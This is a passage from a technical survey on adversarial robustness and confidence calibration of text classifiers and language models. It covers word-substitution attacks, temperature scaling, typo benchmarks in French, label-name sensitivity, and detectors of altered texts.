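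Raina and colleagues checked this by comparing how the searches ranked each review's words with the original classifier and with the rescaled one. The rank correlation averaged only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With two labels and exact arithmetic, changing the temperature would never reverse the order of two scores, so rounding probably explains much of the disagreement.

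The last column of the table shows that almost none of the gain was real. Fitting a temperature on labelled validation texts removed the entire gain of 36.5 percentage points under TextFooler and cut the gain under DeepWordBug from 45.5 points to 1.5.

Fitting a temperature in the usual way worked less well for a version with scores close to 0.5. Under DeepWordBug, that version's accuracy was 32.18%, and recalibration lowered it only to 31.52%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a good value was hard to fit because the temperature had to lie in the narrow range between 0 and 1. They then searched directly for the temperature at which DeepWordBug was most successful on validation texts. With that temperature, accuracy fell to 21.98%, close to the original classifier's 20.11%.

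### The same effect as an accident of training

A developer can create this illusion of robustness unintentionally. Raina and colleagues adapted a published adversarial training method from image classification to text. A DeBERTa model trained this way had 56.54% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, more than three times its accuracy after ordinary training. But its average confidence was 99.97%, and its accuracy under TextFooler fell to 18.36% after recalibration.

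They traced the high confidence to one detail of the method, which rescales the gradient to a fixed length at every training step. Without this rescaling, average confidence was 96.98%. Adding it to ordinary training, with no altered examples, raised average confidence to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%. After recalibration, that accuracy fell to 18.79%.

All these classifiers scored between 87% and 89% on unedited reviews, so their accuracy there did not reveal the problem. Testing with edits made against another classifier did not fully reveal it either. When Raina and colleagues took the edits that TextFooler had found for the ordinary DeBERTa and applied them to the one with adversarial training, the
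second classifier still got 52.47% right. They therefore recommend recalibrating every classifier before measuring its robustness, even if the developer has no reason to suspect extreme scores.

### Raising the temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also tried to produce a gain that would survive recalibration by dividing the logits by a high temperature throughout training. This pulls the probabilities together, so the network has to push its logits further apart to lower its loss. The researchers argue that an edit must then change the logits more to flip the label.

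But larger logits cannot be the whole explanation. If training doubled every logit margin and also doubled the effect of every edit, the same edits would flip the label. For fewer edits to flip the label, the margins must grow faster than the effects of the edits. Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

On film reviews, a training temperature of 200 did produce a gain. These are the accuracies after recalibration:

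| Test | Training temperature 1 | Training temperature 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited reviews | 88.56% | 87.55% |
| BAE | 32.40% | 35.83% |
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 26.83% |
| PWWS | 21.36% | 31.49% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 35.18% |

The method also helped when combined with adversarial training, except against the kind of edit used in that training. For example, a classifier trained to withstand synonym swaps improved from 15.13% to 27.36% under TextFooler.

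The benefit varied between datasets. On Twitter messages labelled with six emotions, a training temperature of 20 made almost no difference to accuracy under TextFooler. A temperature of 200 raised it from 6.53% to 11.82%, but accuracy on unedited messages dropped from 92.72% to 85.67%. On news topics, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%. When Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of the news articles, the same temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 32.33% to 38.33%. They do not know why the full dataset gave the opposite result.

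Even where the gain in robustness was real, most of the apparent gain disappeared after recalibration. The film-review classifier trained at a temperature of 200 had an accuracy of 56.62% under the TextFooler attack before recalibration and 26.83% after it.

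## Experiments with typos, rewordings and changed label names

Experiments with typos and rewordings come closer to measuring how often a score moves in everyday use than searches for edits that move it, because people who make a typo or rephrase a sentence don't check how a classifier will react. If a reviewer misspells "wonderful" as "wonderfull", the score should stay about the same because the correct label is still positive, but it should change if the reviewer replaces "wonderful" with "tedious".

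A classifier can pass a test of edits that shouldn't change its answer, such as typos, by ignoring the text. A program that gives every review a score of 0.70 would pass, but its score would also stay the same if an edit added the word "tedious". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test of edits that usually should change the answer. For ten language datasets, experts made small changes to test examples by hand, and most of these changed the correct answer. An original and its altered versions form a contrast set. Models of that time did markedly worse on the altered examples than on the original tests, in some cases by as much as 25%, although nobody had searched for edits that would fool them.

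### Missing accents and mistyped letters in French

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (October 2026) tests typing errors in French. People often drop an apostrophe ("jai" for "j'ai"), leave out an accent ("ecole" for "école") or hit a neighbouring key. A program made these changes to questions from seven tasks, including rating product reviews, reading comprehension and mathematics. For each task and each kind of error, it made a lightly and a heavily edited version of 200 questions, which gives 7 × 3 × 200 = 4,200 triplets of original, light and heavy versions. The heavy version keeps the light edits and adds more, until about 10% of the words have a typo or a missing accent. For apostrophes the share is 5%, because fewer words have one.

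The researchers took care to keep the correct answers unchanged. Their program left numbers alone and avoided some changes that produce a different word, such as "d'eux" ("of them") becoming "deux" ("two"). Two language models checked every triplet, and three people with good French checked a random sample of 210 as well as the doubtful cases. The researchers replaced four triplets.

They then tested six general-purpose language models, three from the Qwen3 family and three from Gemma 3, on 3,360 of the triplets. The table compares the original texts with the heavily edited ones. The last column counts every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

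| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% → 72.2% | 0.370 → 0.388 | 0.047 → 0.056 | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% → 77.1% | 0.314 → 0.323 | 0.065 → 0.060 | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% → 80.0% | 0.276 → 0.289 | 0.038 → 0.046 | 4.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% → 61.1% | 0.597 → 0.608 | 0.240 → 0.242 | 11.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% → 74.7% | 0.394 → 0.407 | 0.164 → 0.168 | 6.7% |
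| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% → 78.0% | 0.368 → 0.379 | 0.164 → 0.166 | 5.4% |

Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The Brier score got worse for every model, but the increase was statistically clear only for the three Qwen models. Within each family, larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities did not always worsen less. ECE showed no consistent trend. It fell for Qwen3-14B, and for Gemma-3-12B it fell after light editing and rose after heavy editing. None of the changes in ECE was large enough to rule out chance.

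Typos lowered accuracy the most. When the text was heavily edited, they reduced it by 0.9 to 4.0 points, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop. On product reviews, its accuracy fell from 56.9% to 50.6%, although this test used only 160 reviews.

The edits changed more answers than the small losses in accuracy reflect. Heavy editing changed 5.9% of Qwen3-8B's answers, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points because 3.4% of all answers went from right to wrong and 1.6% went from wrong to right. Gemma-3-4B changed nearly twice as many answers, but its accuracy fell less because more of the changes cancelled out.

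The researchers also deleted the edited words altogether. On average, this reduced the correct answer's lead over its closest rival more than misspelling the words had, so a misspelled word usually still carries some information. The pattern reversed for the two smaller Gemma models among answers that the edits had turned from right to wrong, where the correct answer did better with the words deleted than misspelled. Some of this reversal comes from selection, because this group includes only cases in which the misspelling did harm.

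### How a steady ECE can hide a change

ECE hardly changes when confidence and accuracy fall together, so a team watching only ECE would miss both changes. For example, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 1.3 points on the heavily edited texts, and its average confidence fell by 1.5.

A large shift within one bin may also not show up in the total ECE. In Qwen3-14B's bin from 40% to 50%, described earlier, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% while average confidence stayed at about 46%. Scores there were about 5 points too low before the edits and 12 points too high after them. If the bin held 4% of all answers, its contribution to the ECE would rise from 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 to 0.04 × 0.12 = 0.005. A slight improvement in a fuller bin can cancel that increase, and the model's total ECE did go down. ECE also ignores the sign of the gap, so a bin that went from 5 points too low to 5 points too high would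 not change it.

This bin is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers chose it as an illustration from ten bins for each of six models, and low-confidence bins hold few answers. For confidence scores between 0.8 and 1.0, the relationship between confidence and accuracy was much the same before and after the edits.

### Clean temperatures and spelling repair

The best temperature for each model was almost the same on clean and edited texts. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.15 on clean texts and 1.17 on heavily edited ones. A temperature fitted on clean texts therefore also lowered the ECE on heavily edited texts for all six models, for example from 0.056 to 0.024 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.166 to 0.031 for Gemma-3-27B.

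This result differs from those of Piccolo and colleagues and of Boulila and colleagues, who found that a temperature fitted on texts from one source could be wrong for texts from another. The size of the change probably explains the difference. The French edits lowered accuracy by less than two points, whereas the emotion classifiers made many more mistakes on unfamiliar datasets. Even in French, using one temperature for all seven tasks made the negative log-likelihood worse on some of them, and fitting a separate temperature for each task removed most of those increases.

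Temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong answer, so the researchers also tried to repair the texts with LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker. They accepted its first suggestion only if it restored an apostrophe or an accent, or replaced one letter with another from a neighbouring key. On heavily edited texts, this raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The repair corrected 83 of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers but made 52 right ones wrong, so the model regained about half of the accuracy it had lost. For at least three of the six models, the gain was too small to rule out chance. Repairing the unedited texts changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

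Combining repair with temperature scaling gave the lowest Brier score for every model at both levels of editing, but not always the lowest ECE. For Qwen3-8B on heavily edited texts, scaling alone lowered the Brier score from 0.388 to 0.384, repair alone to 0.378, and both together to 0.374.

### Why searches find so many more flips

The heavy edits turned 3% to 8% of each model's correct answers into wrong ones. Raina and colleagues' four searches on film reviews turned 65% to 80% of DeBERTa's correct labels into wrong ones. The models, tasks and languages differ, so only the rough size of the gap is informative.

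Both results can be true of the same classifier because a search tries many edits on each text. Suppose each random edit independently has a 3% chance of changing the predicted label. A program that makes 107 attempts per text, the average TextFooler needed in Enhos and colleagues' comparison, would then find a label change for 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁷, or 96%, of the texts. This figure is only illustrative, since real attempts are not independent and real searches do not choose edits at random.

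### Restating the same rule

Typed decision models and general-purpose language models read a question as well as a text, and a developer can word that question in many ways. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording matters in *Typedbench*. They generated artificial texts whose correct labels follow from a stated rule. The hardest task was to give support tickets a priority from 0 to 4. A ticket starts with 0, 1 or 2 points for the urgency of the issue, and gets one more if the customer is angry and another if they have a gold or enterprise account. For example, if an angry enterprise customer wants to change the email address on a working account, the ticket gets 1 point for urgency, 1 for anger and 1 for the account type, so its priority is 3.

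The researchers worded this rule six ways and tested each version on the same 500 tickets. Kev, in the table below, is a family of open typed decision models. The two general-purpose models could answer only with an option's letter.

| Model | Median accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 87.4% | 70.8%–94.6% |
| Kev-9B | 56.5% | 47.6%–66.0% |
| Kev-4B | 44.6% | 38.2%–52.8% |
| Laya, English version | 34.3% | 22.0%–37.2% |
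| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 64.0%–71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.1% | 33.2%–58.4% |

Jev was the most accurate model on this task, but its accuracy varied by 24 points across the six wordings. Qwen3.5-9B varied by 25 points and Gemma 4 by only 7, so the typed format is not the only possible cause. The researchers wrote all six wordings before testing any model, so they did not find the worst one by searching for low accuracy. Three further wordings, designed to mislead, lowered Jev's accuracy even more. In one of these, the researchers added that most tickets are routine and that 1 is the typical answer.

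The wording mattered much less on easier questions. With every wording, Jev correctly judged how urgently each of 500 emails needed a response. A fine-tuned encoder is unaffected by the wording because its only input is the text being classified. The one Sharma and colleagues trained was always right, but it had learned from thousands of tickets made with the same templates.

Changes to the tickets affected Jev less than changes to the question. The researchers tried typos, extra spaces and different capitalisation, among other changes, on 200 tickets. Jev's largest drop was 6 points, on the priority question, when they put the whole ticket in capitals. Some of that drop may be justified, because capitals can suggest anger, which raises the priority. Laya was much more sensitive to changes in the tickets. Its English version lost 30.5 points of accuracy at choosing the right department when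 the ticket was in capitals.

Jev's probabilities were also miscalibrated under the standard wording. On ticket priority, its ECE was 2.2 times what a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would show by chance, and the best temperature was 0.66, which suggests underconfidence. Sharma and colleagues calculated the effect on a team that assigns a penalty of 2 to a priority one level too low and 1 to a priority one level too high. Using Jev's top answers gave a total penalty of 1,080 per 10,000 tickets. Using its probabilities to pick the level with the lowest expected penalty gave 2,300. Jev had put too much probability on the next level up, so this method raised many priorities that were already right.

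### Option names that outweigh their definitions

A developer using a typed decision model gives each option a short name and a definition. The definition should contain the rule for choosing that option, so renaming the options should not affect the answer. Azizi and colleagues tested this on 833 texts, mostly film reviews, comparing Laya with VON, another open typed decision model. In the last row below, the two names are swapped, so the option called "negative" has the definition of a positive review. The correct answer is still the option whose definition fits the text.

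| Names | Definitions | Laya's accuracy | VON's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary | No | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| A, B and so on | Yes | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| A, B and so on | No | 56.9% | 51.0% |
| Swapped | Yes | 13.6% | 85.1% |

Laya was right 79.7% of the time when the label names were only letters, so it could use the definitions. But when the names were informative, deleting the definitions made no difference, and when the names were swapped to conflict with the definitions, Laya's answers usually matched the name. Its confidence score was not useful for detecting these errors. Average confidence fell only from 0.40 to 0.34 after the swap, and the score's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers dropped from 0.81 to 0.24, which means wrong answers now tended to have higher scores than right ones.

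Azizi and colleagues rely mainly on a second test that avoids contradictory requests, since a request with swapped names arguably contradicts itself. They generated 3,500 support tickets and put the rule for handling them only in the definitions, for example that a ticket should go to a manager if an enterprise customer asks for a refund. Laya was right 74.2% of the time with the sensible names "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% of the time with the names A and B. Adding a sentence saying that the names meant nothing raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

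Earlier in 2026, Sun and colleagues had found that renaming the options changed Jev's answers, which they attributed to the output layer that restricts such models to the listed options. Azizi and colleagues found that renaming options also changed the answers of ordinary language models. On the same kind of tickets, replacing the names with letters raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 78.9% to 90.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to almost every ticket when the options were letters, and its accuracy fell from 63.8% to 51.4%.

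Laya's sensitivity to label names came from one line of code, which puts the name in front of each definition before the text reaches the network, while VON passes on only the definition. When the researchers removed the names from Laya's input without retraining it, its accuracy no longer depended on them. Adding the names to VON's input lowered its accuracy with swapped names from 85.1% to 22.8%. Removing the names raised Laya's accuracy on the tickets to 89.1% but lowered it on the film reviews and similar texts from 84.9% to 80.7%, because the names were helpful there. Nobody outside TypeSafe can check whether the effect in Jev has the same cause, but a developer can test for the effect by sending a question twice with different option names and comparing the probabilities.

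### Probabilities that do not add up

A developer can also ask about the same label in different forms. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.7 to "the review is positive", it should give 0.3 to "the review is not positive". Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, checked such relations on 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. Write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the probabilities of "yes" when the question is whether each label applies, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ for the probabilities when the question is whether it does not. For each label k, the rules of probability require

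sₖ + nₖ = 1

and, across the three labels,

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1

These checks can be run without knowing the correct labels. Li, He and Li applied them to Jev and to the language model Qwen3.8-27B. They obtained Qwen's probabilities both from its tokens and from its written statements.

| Measure | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, tokens | Qwen3.8-27B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of sₖ + nₖ from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
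| "Yes" to both questions, of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both questions, of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev came closest to satisfying the first rule. Its answers vary slightly between identical requests, but this would account for a distance of only 0.013. Most of its inconsistencies occurred on uncertain answers. The average distance was 0.142 when the probability that a label applied was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's token probabilities did not become more consistent at the extremes, and it often gave a low probability to both a statement and its opposite.

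Jev did worse on the second rule. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each text, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts, so it overestimated each label by almost 0.05 on average. This error is invisible when the developer asks which of the three labels applies, because softmax or a similar step then forces the probabilities to add up to 1. Asking about each label separately and asking which one applies gave probabilities for the same label that differed by 0.09 on average, so a threshold that suits one form of the question may be wrong for the other.

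Some of these gaps may reflect sensitivity to wording rather than a failure of logic. Asking whether a label does not apply means the same as asking whether one of the other two does, yet Jev's answers to these two questions differed by 0.06 on average, about the size of its violation of the first rule. Testing plain paraphrases would help separate the two explanations, but Li, He and Li did not do so.

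### Scores that should have moved

In January 2026, researchers reported that confidence estimates for language models could stay steady under rewording but fail to change when the answer was different. Several of the experiments on typed decision models show the same weakness.

The simplest case is adding "Is it false that" before a yes/no question, which should change the probability of "yes" from p to 1 − p. Azizi and colleagues found that it hardly changed in any of the four typed decision models they tested. The accuracy of the Laya version in the table fell from 64.2% to 35.8%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model kept all its answers while all the correct answers were reversed. VON, which ignores option names completely, gave its original answer to 97% of the reversed questions.

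Other models did better. When Sharma and colleagues asked whether a customer was angry and then whether the customer was calm, Jev and the two larger Kev models each gave two probabilities that added up to about one. Laya again gave largely the same answer to both questions. Jev's accuracy fell by 23 points on a less direct reversal, when the question was whether an email was safe to treat as genuine instead of whether it was phishing.

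Sharma and colleagues also deleted the customer's account type from the support tickets, which left two priority levels equally likely. A well-calibrated model should give each about 0.5. The Kev models reacted to the deletion, averaging between 0.28 and 0.51 confidence in their top answer, but Jev averaged 0.89. A rule that accepts every label with at least 0.80 confidence would accept many of these labels, although the tickets no longer contain enough information to determine the right priority.

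## Tests of low confidence as a warning flag

A confidence flag helps only if the predictions that need checking have low confidence. Some teams want to find wrong answers, such as a sarcastic film review that the classifier labelled positive. Others want to find fragile inputs, where a small edit that preserves the meaning can flip the label, even though the classifier may have labelled the original correctly. A flag might also detect texts that somebody has already edited to change the label. Low confidence can be a good sign of one of these problems but a poor sign of another, so each use needs its own test.

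### Wrong answers

Using low confidence to find mistakes goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They found that networks tend to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, even when the scores are poorly calibrated. Their rule, a threshold on the highest probability, is still the standard baseline for newer methods.

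A system that withholds low-confidence labels can be measured by its coverage, which is the share of texts it labels, and its error rate on those texts. In the earlier example of 100 film reviews, the classifier is wrong about 20. If it withholds every label with a confidence below 0.90, its coverage is 60%, and the error rate falls from 20% to 10%. It could label 80 reviews without a mistake if every correct label had a higher confidence than every wrong one. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the expected error rate would stay at 20% however many labels it withheld.

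In *Making Pre-trained Language Models both Task-solvers and Self-calibrators*, Chen, Wang and Ji (2023) measured how well confidence separates right from wrong answers for T5, a 2019 language model. For each task, they trained it on one collection of texts and tested it on that collection and two others. The table below shows results for a task in which the model had to decide whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. The last column gives the average confidence of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

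| Test texts | AUROC of low confidence for mistakes | Gap in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, same source as training | 0.86 | 15.2 points |
| Film reviews | 0.79 | 16.6 points |
| Twitter messages | 0.72 | 12.7 points |
| Sentence pairs, same source as training | 0.82 | 12.3 points |
| Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.51 | 2.6 points |
| Sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model | 0.44 | −2.3 points |

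Confidence was informative on texts like those in training, and less so on reviews and messages from other sources. On the two collections that researchers had designed to be misleading, it was about as good as guessing or slightly worse, so a low-confidence flag would have helped least on the texts most likely to mislead the model.

Even on the product reviews, confidence averaged only 15 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and many mistakes had high scores. Chen and colleagues warn that with such a small gap, a flag's results can depend heavily on the exact threshold.

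They tried to widen the gap with extra training. They split the training texts into two halves, trained a model on each half, and used it to label the other half to find which texts a model gets wrong when it hasn't seen them before. They then taught T5 to also judge whether a proposed label for a text is true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the new confidence.

On product reviews, the gap grew from 15.2 to 42.5 points, but the AUROC rose only from 0.858 to 0.874. A wider gap makes the exact threshold less important, but the ranking hardly changed, so the trade-off between coverage and errors probably did not improve much. In a preliminary experiment, the new score had an AUROC of 0.89 when the model received both the text and the proposed label, and still 0.84 when it received only the text. The model had apparently learned mostly to recognise difficult texts.

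*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* gives more recent figures on how many answers to the unedited French questions were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.8. The last column shows what these figures imply for a flag set at 0.8.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong with confidence of at least 0.8 | Share of mistakes the flag misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 7.7% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.6% | 8.1% | 37% |
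| Qwen3-32B | 19.4% | 2.8% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.6% | 24.6% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24.1% | 17.7% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 21.3% | 16.6% | 78% |

Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B are almost equally accurate, but the same low-confidence flag misses 37% of Qwen3-14B's mistakes and 78% of Gemma-3-27B's. Gemma-3-27B's confident mistakes make up 16.6% of all its answers, so at least 16.6% of its unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 21.3% of its answers when no flag is used.

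Much of the difference comes from calibration, since the Gemma models are far more overconfident. The best temperature for Gemma-3-27B is 2.38, which lowers a score of about 0.96 to 0.80 when there are two options. A team could therefore either scale the scores or raise the threshold, but it cannot reuse one model's threshold for another. It also cannot keep the old threshold after adding temperature scaling to a classifier already in use. Chen and colleagues found that after scaling, almost no product reviews had a label accepted at their strictest thresholds.

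### Measuring how fragile a text is

A test of whether confidence reveals fragile inputs needs a measure of fragility that does not itself depend on confidence. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, measure it by the smallest edit that flips a text's label:

δ(x) = min G(x, x′), over all allowed edits x′ with label(x′) ≠ label(x)

Here x is the original text, x′ is an edited version, and G measures how far the edit moves the meaning. A common choice is

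G(x, x′) = 1 − h · h′

where h and h′ are vectors of length one that a separate network computes for the two texts. If the vectors are identical, the distance is zero. The search program determines which edits are allowed. TextFooler, for example, accepts only certain synonyms, and it limits the distance between the old and new words as well as between the texts.

For TextFooler, Raina and Gales call a text attackable if δ is below 0.15 and robust if it is above 0.35. Suppose three edits flip the label of a film review, at distances of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.31. δ is the smallest of these, 0.12, so the review is attackable. A review with a δ of 0.40 is robust, and one with a δ of 0.25 is neither.

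Finding δ means searching for edits repeatedly under different limits, which is slow and requires access to the classifier. Raina and Gales therefore trained a detector to predict attackability from the text alone. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet as classifiers, then used TextFooler to find which of 872 film reviews and 2,000 Twitter messages were attackable for each one. For each classifier, they trained a small network to predict attackability from the vector that the classifier computes for a text. For a new text, they average the three networks' predictions.

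They tested the detector on new texts and on ELECTRA, a classifier not used in its training. They compared it with two simple rules that treat the texts with the lowest confidence scores as attackable and those with the highest as robust. One rule uses ELECTRA's own confidence, and the other uses the average confidence of the other three classifiers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are attackable with the share of attackable texts that are flagged. "Attackable for all four" means that TextFooler needs only a small edit to fool each classifier.

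| Texts to find | ELECTRA's confidence | Confidence of the other three | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable film reviews | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.461 |
| Attackable Twitter messages | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| Film reviews attackable for all four | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.281 |
| Twitter messages attackable for all four | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.435 |
| Robust film reviews | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.476 |
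| Robust Twitter messages | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.220 |

The trained detector did better in every row, although an F1 score of 0.461 is still modest. A detector would get that score if, for example, it flagged 46% of the attackable reviews and 46% of its flags were correct. The scores also slightly overstate the performance of all three methods, because each is the best F1 over all possible thresholds.

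Confidence may have been even less useful than the table suggests. A rule that flags every text has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of texts that should be flagged. If 14% of the film reviews were attackable, flagging everything would also score about 0.244. The two confidence rules use different classifiers but score almost the same in each row, as you would expect if neither did much better than flagging everything.

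Confidence did better than the trained detector on the narrower task of finding film reviews that were attackable for ELECTRA but not for all three of the other classifiers. It scored 0.165, and the detector scored 0.130. The detector learns what makes a text easy to flip in general, so it can easily miss weaknesses that only one classifier has.

### Fragility depends on the kind of edit

When Raina and Gales tested the detector with BAE instead of TextFooler, it lost its advantage at finding film reviews that BAE could easily flip on all four classifiers. All three methods scored exactly 0.555, which again suggests that none of them beat flagging every text. The detector kept some of its advantage at recognising robust film reviews, scoring 0.250 compared with 0.129 for the average confidence of the other classifiers.

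How fragile a text is under TextFooler barely predicts how fragile it is under BAE. When Raina and Gales ranked the same texts by the smallest edit each search needed, the rank correlation was between 0.03 and 0.17. Each search may allow edits that the other forbids, so the smallest label-changing edit can be much larger for one than for the other.

They also ran four searches, including these two, on the film reviews with each search's usual limits. Each search flipped 61% to 85% of the labels that a classifier had got right, and at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98% of these reviews. Many of those edits probably changed the review's meaning, judging by human checks of TextFooler and BAE. Still, nearly every text counts as fragile if enough kinds of edit are allowed, so a flag for fragile inputs has to be defined for particular kinds of edit.

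### Small margins and ordinary typing errors

Low confidence is a much better warning sign for ordinary edits. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, the quarter of correct answers with the smallest probability margins had the most flips. The table shows the difference under heavy editing. The last two columns are calculated from the number of answers in each group.

| Model | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of these in the smallest-margin group | Rate in that group | Rate in the other groups |
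|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 115 | 86% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90 | 83% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79 | 94% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 178 | 63% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 116 | 85% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90 | 87% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

With light editing, the smallest-margin group contained 73% to 97% of these flips. Flagging that group would therefore catch most of the answers that a few typos or missing accents can spoil, but it would also flag many stable answers. For Qwen3-8B, heavy editing spoiled only 99 of the about 621 answers in the group.

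These figures do not directly measure how well a flag would work in use. The groups contain only correct answers, but a team does not know in advance which answers are correct. The margins also come from the unedited questions. If a customer makes a typo, the team sees only the margin for the misspelled version.

Qwen3-8B's confidence scores on the edited texts are nevertheless encouraging. Heavy editing raised the share of answers that were wrong by 1.8 percentage points, but the share that were both wrong and given a confidence of at least 0.8 rose by only 0.2 points. Flagging answers with confidence below 0.8 would therefore have covered most of the increase.

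These results differ so much from those of Raina and Gales partly because TextFooler searches for the most damaging edits to each text, which can overcome a margin too large for a typical typo to overcome. The two tests also measure different things, since the French benchmark records whether a given set of edits changes the answer, while Raina and Gales measure how much an edit must change the meaning to change the answer.

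### Why some confident texts are fragile

The probability margin measures how far ahead the chosen label is, but not how quickly an edit can remove that lead. The first-order estimate gives a rough idea of the distance. If the gradient g has length |g|, moving the embeddings by a distance d in the worst direction lowers the logit margin m by about |g| × d, so the label flips at

d ≈ m / |g|

Suppose one review has a score of 0.95 and another a score of 0.70, with logit margins of 2.94 and 0.85. If the gradient has a length of 10 for the first review and 2 for the second, the labels flip at distances of about 0.29 and 0.42. The review with the higher score is therefore easier to flip. The actual distance also depends on which synonyms are available.

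In the French results, edits affected some answers much more than others. For Gemma-3-4B, heavy editing reduced the correct answer's lead, measured as a logit gap, by 0.11 on average, but by 3.5 among the 178 answers that went from right to wrong. With two options, a drop of 3.5 can flip an answer given with a confidence of 0.97. Some difference between these averages is unavoidable, because answers that flipped must have lost their whole lead. But small drops alone could not have flipped the 65 answers outside the smallest-margin group.

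The corresponding drop for the flipped answers of Qwen3-8B was only 1.1, compared with 3.5 for Gemma-3-4B. Part of the difference comes from scale, because Gemma-3-4B is overconfident. Its logits lie too far apart, and its best temperature is about 2. Dividing its drop by that temperature still leaves about 1.7. The overconfidence and the larger drops may help explain why the margin was a weaker warning sign for Gemma-3-4B than for the other models.

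Raina and Gales found a similar problem with images in an earlier paper, *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023). A trained detector again identified attackable images better than confidence did, and they concluded that uncertainty is a poor substitute for the distance to the nearest label change. This is compatible with Ngnawé and colleagues' good results with the logit margin, which came from image classifiers trained to withstand small changes. In Raina and Gales's tests, different searches ranked the images in nearly the same order of fragility, unlike with text. Searches for image edits can all change the same pixels by small amounts, while each text search has its own list of permitted words.

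### Detecting texts that somebody has altered

When someone edits a text to flip its label, the classifier's confidence in the new label is often lower than usual, because many searches for such edits stop as soon as the label changes. Chen and colleagues used T5's confidence to separate ordinary texts from texts altered by one of five such searches. The AUROC ranged from 0.75 for PWWS to 0.84 for HotFlip.

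Their extra training raised these values to between 0.85 and 0.88. The gain was largest for PWWS, at almost 0.10. This may be because the training data included texts in which the researchers had randomly replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, which PWWS also uses. The improvement could be smaller for edits that differ more from the training data.

Other detectors use signals besides confidence. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure how much hiding individual words changes a text's vector. This vector is the average of the text's token vectors in the network's last layer. Their program uses gradients to find the 20 words with the most influence on the prediction, hides each in turn, and records how far the text's vector moves. A small network then uses the resulting list of numbers to classify the text as altered or unaltered.

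Hiding a word moved the vectors of altered texts about twice as far as those of ordinary texts (0.028 on average, compared with 0.014). Tuck and Verma think this is because altered texts lie close to the border between two labels, where the network is more sensitive to changes.

They compared their method with two earlier detectors. TextShield uses several gradient-based measures of word importance. A sharpness detector looks for small changes to the embeddings that make the classifier's loss rise steeply. The table covers 18 combinations of three datasets, three searches and two encoders. Half of the texts in each test set were altered, and every alteration had flipped the classifier's label.

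| Detector | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPS, words chosen by gradient | 88.5% | 75.5%–96.8% |
| GPS, words chosen at random | 77.5% | 60.6%–93.6% |
| TextShield | 84.2% | 73.1%–91.7% |
| Sharpness | 85.7% | 77.5%–91.2% |

Choosing the words by gradient clearly helped. The method did worst on film reviews that BERT-Attack, a search that uses BERT to suggest replacement words, had altered to fool DeBERTa. It did best on film reviews in which DeepWordBug had changed individual letters.

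Tuck and Verma also tested whether a detector trained on one search works on another. After training on TextFooler's edits, GPS had an F1 score of 0.90 on similar edits and 0.92 on DeepWordBug's. After training on DeepWordBug's letter changes, its F1 score was 0.94 on those but only 0.65 on BERT-Attack's word changes. The sharpness detector's F1 score varied less across searches, but it fell from 0.91 to 0.76 when Tuck and Verma set the detector up on restaurant and business reviews and tested it on film reviews.

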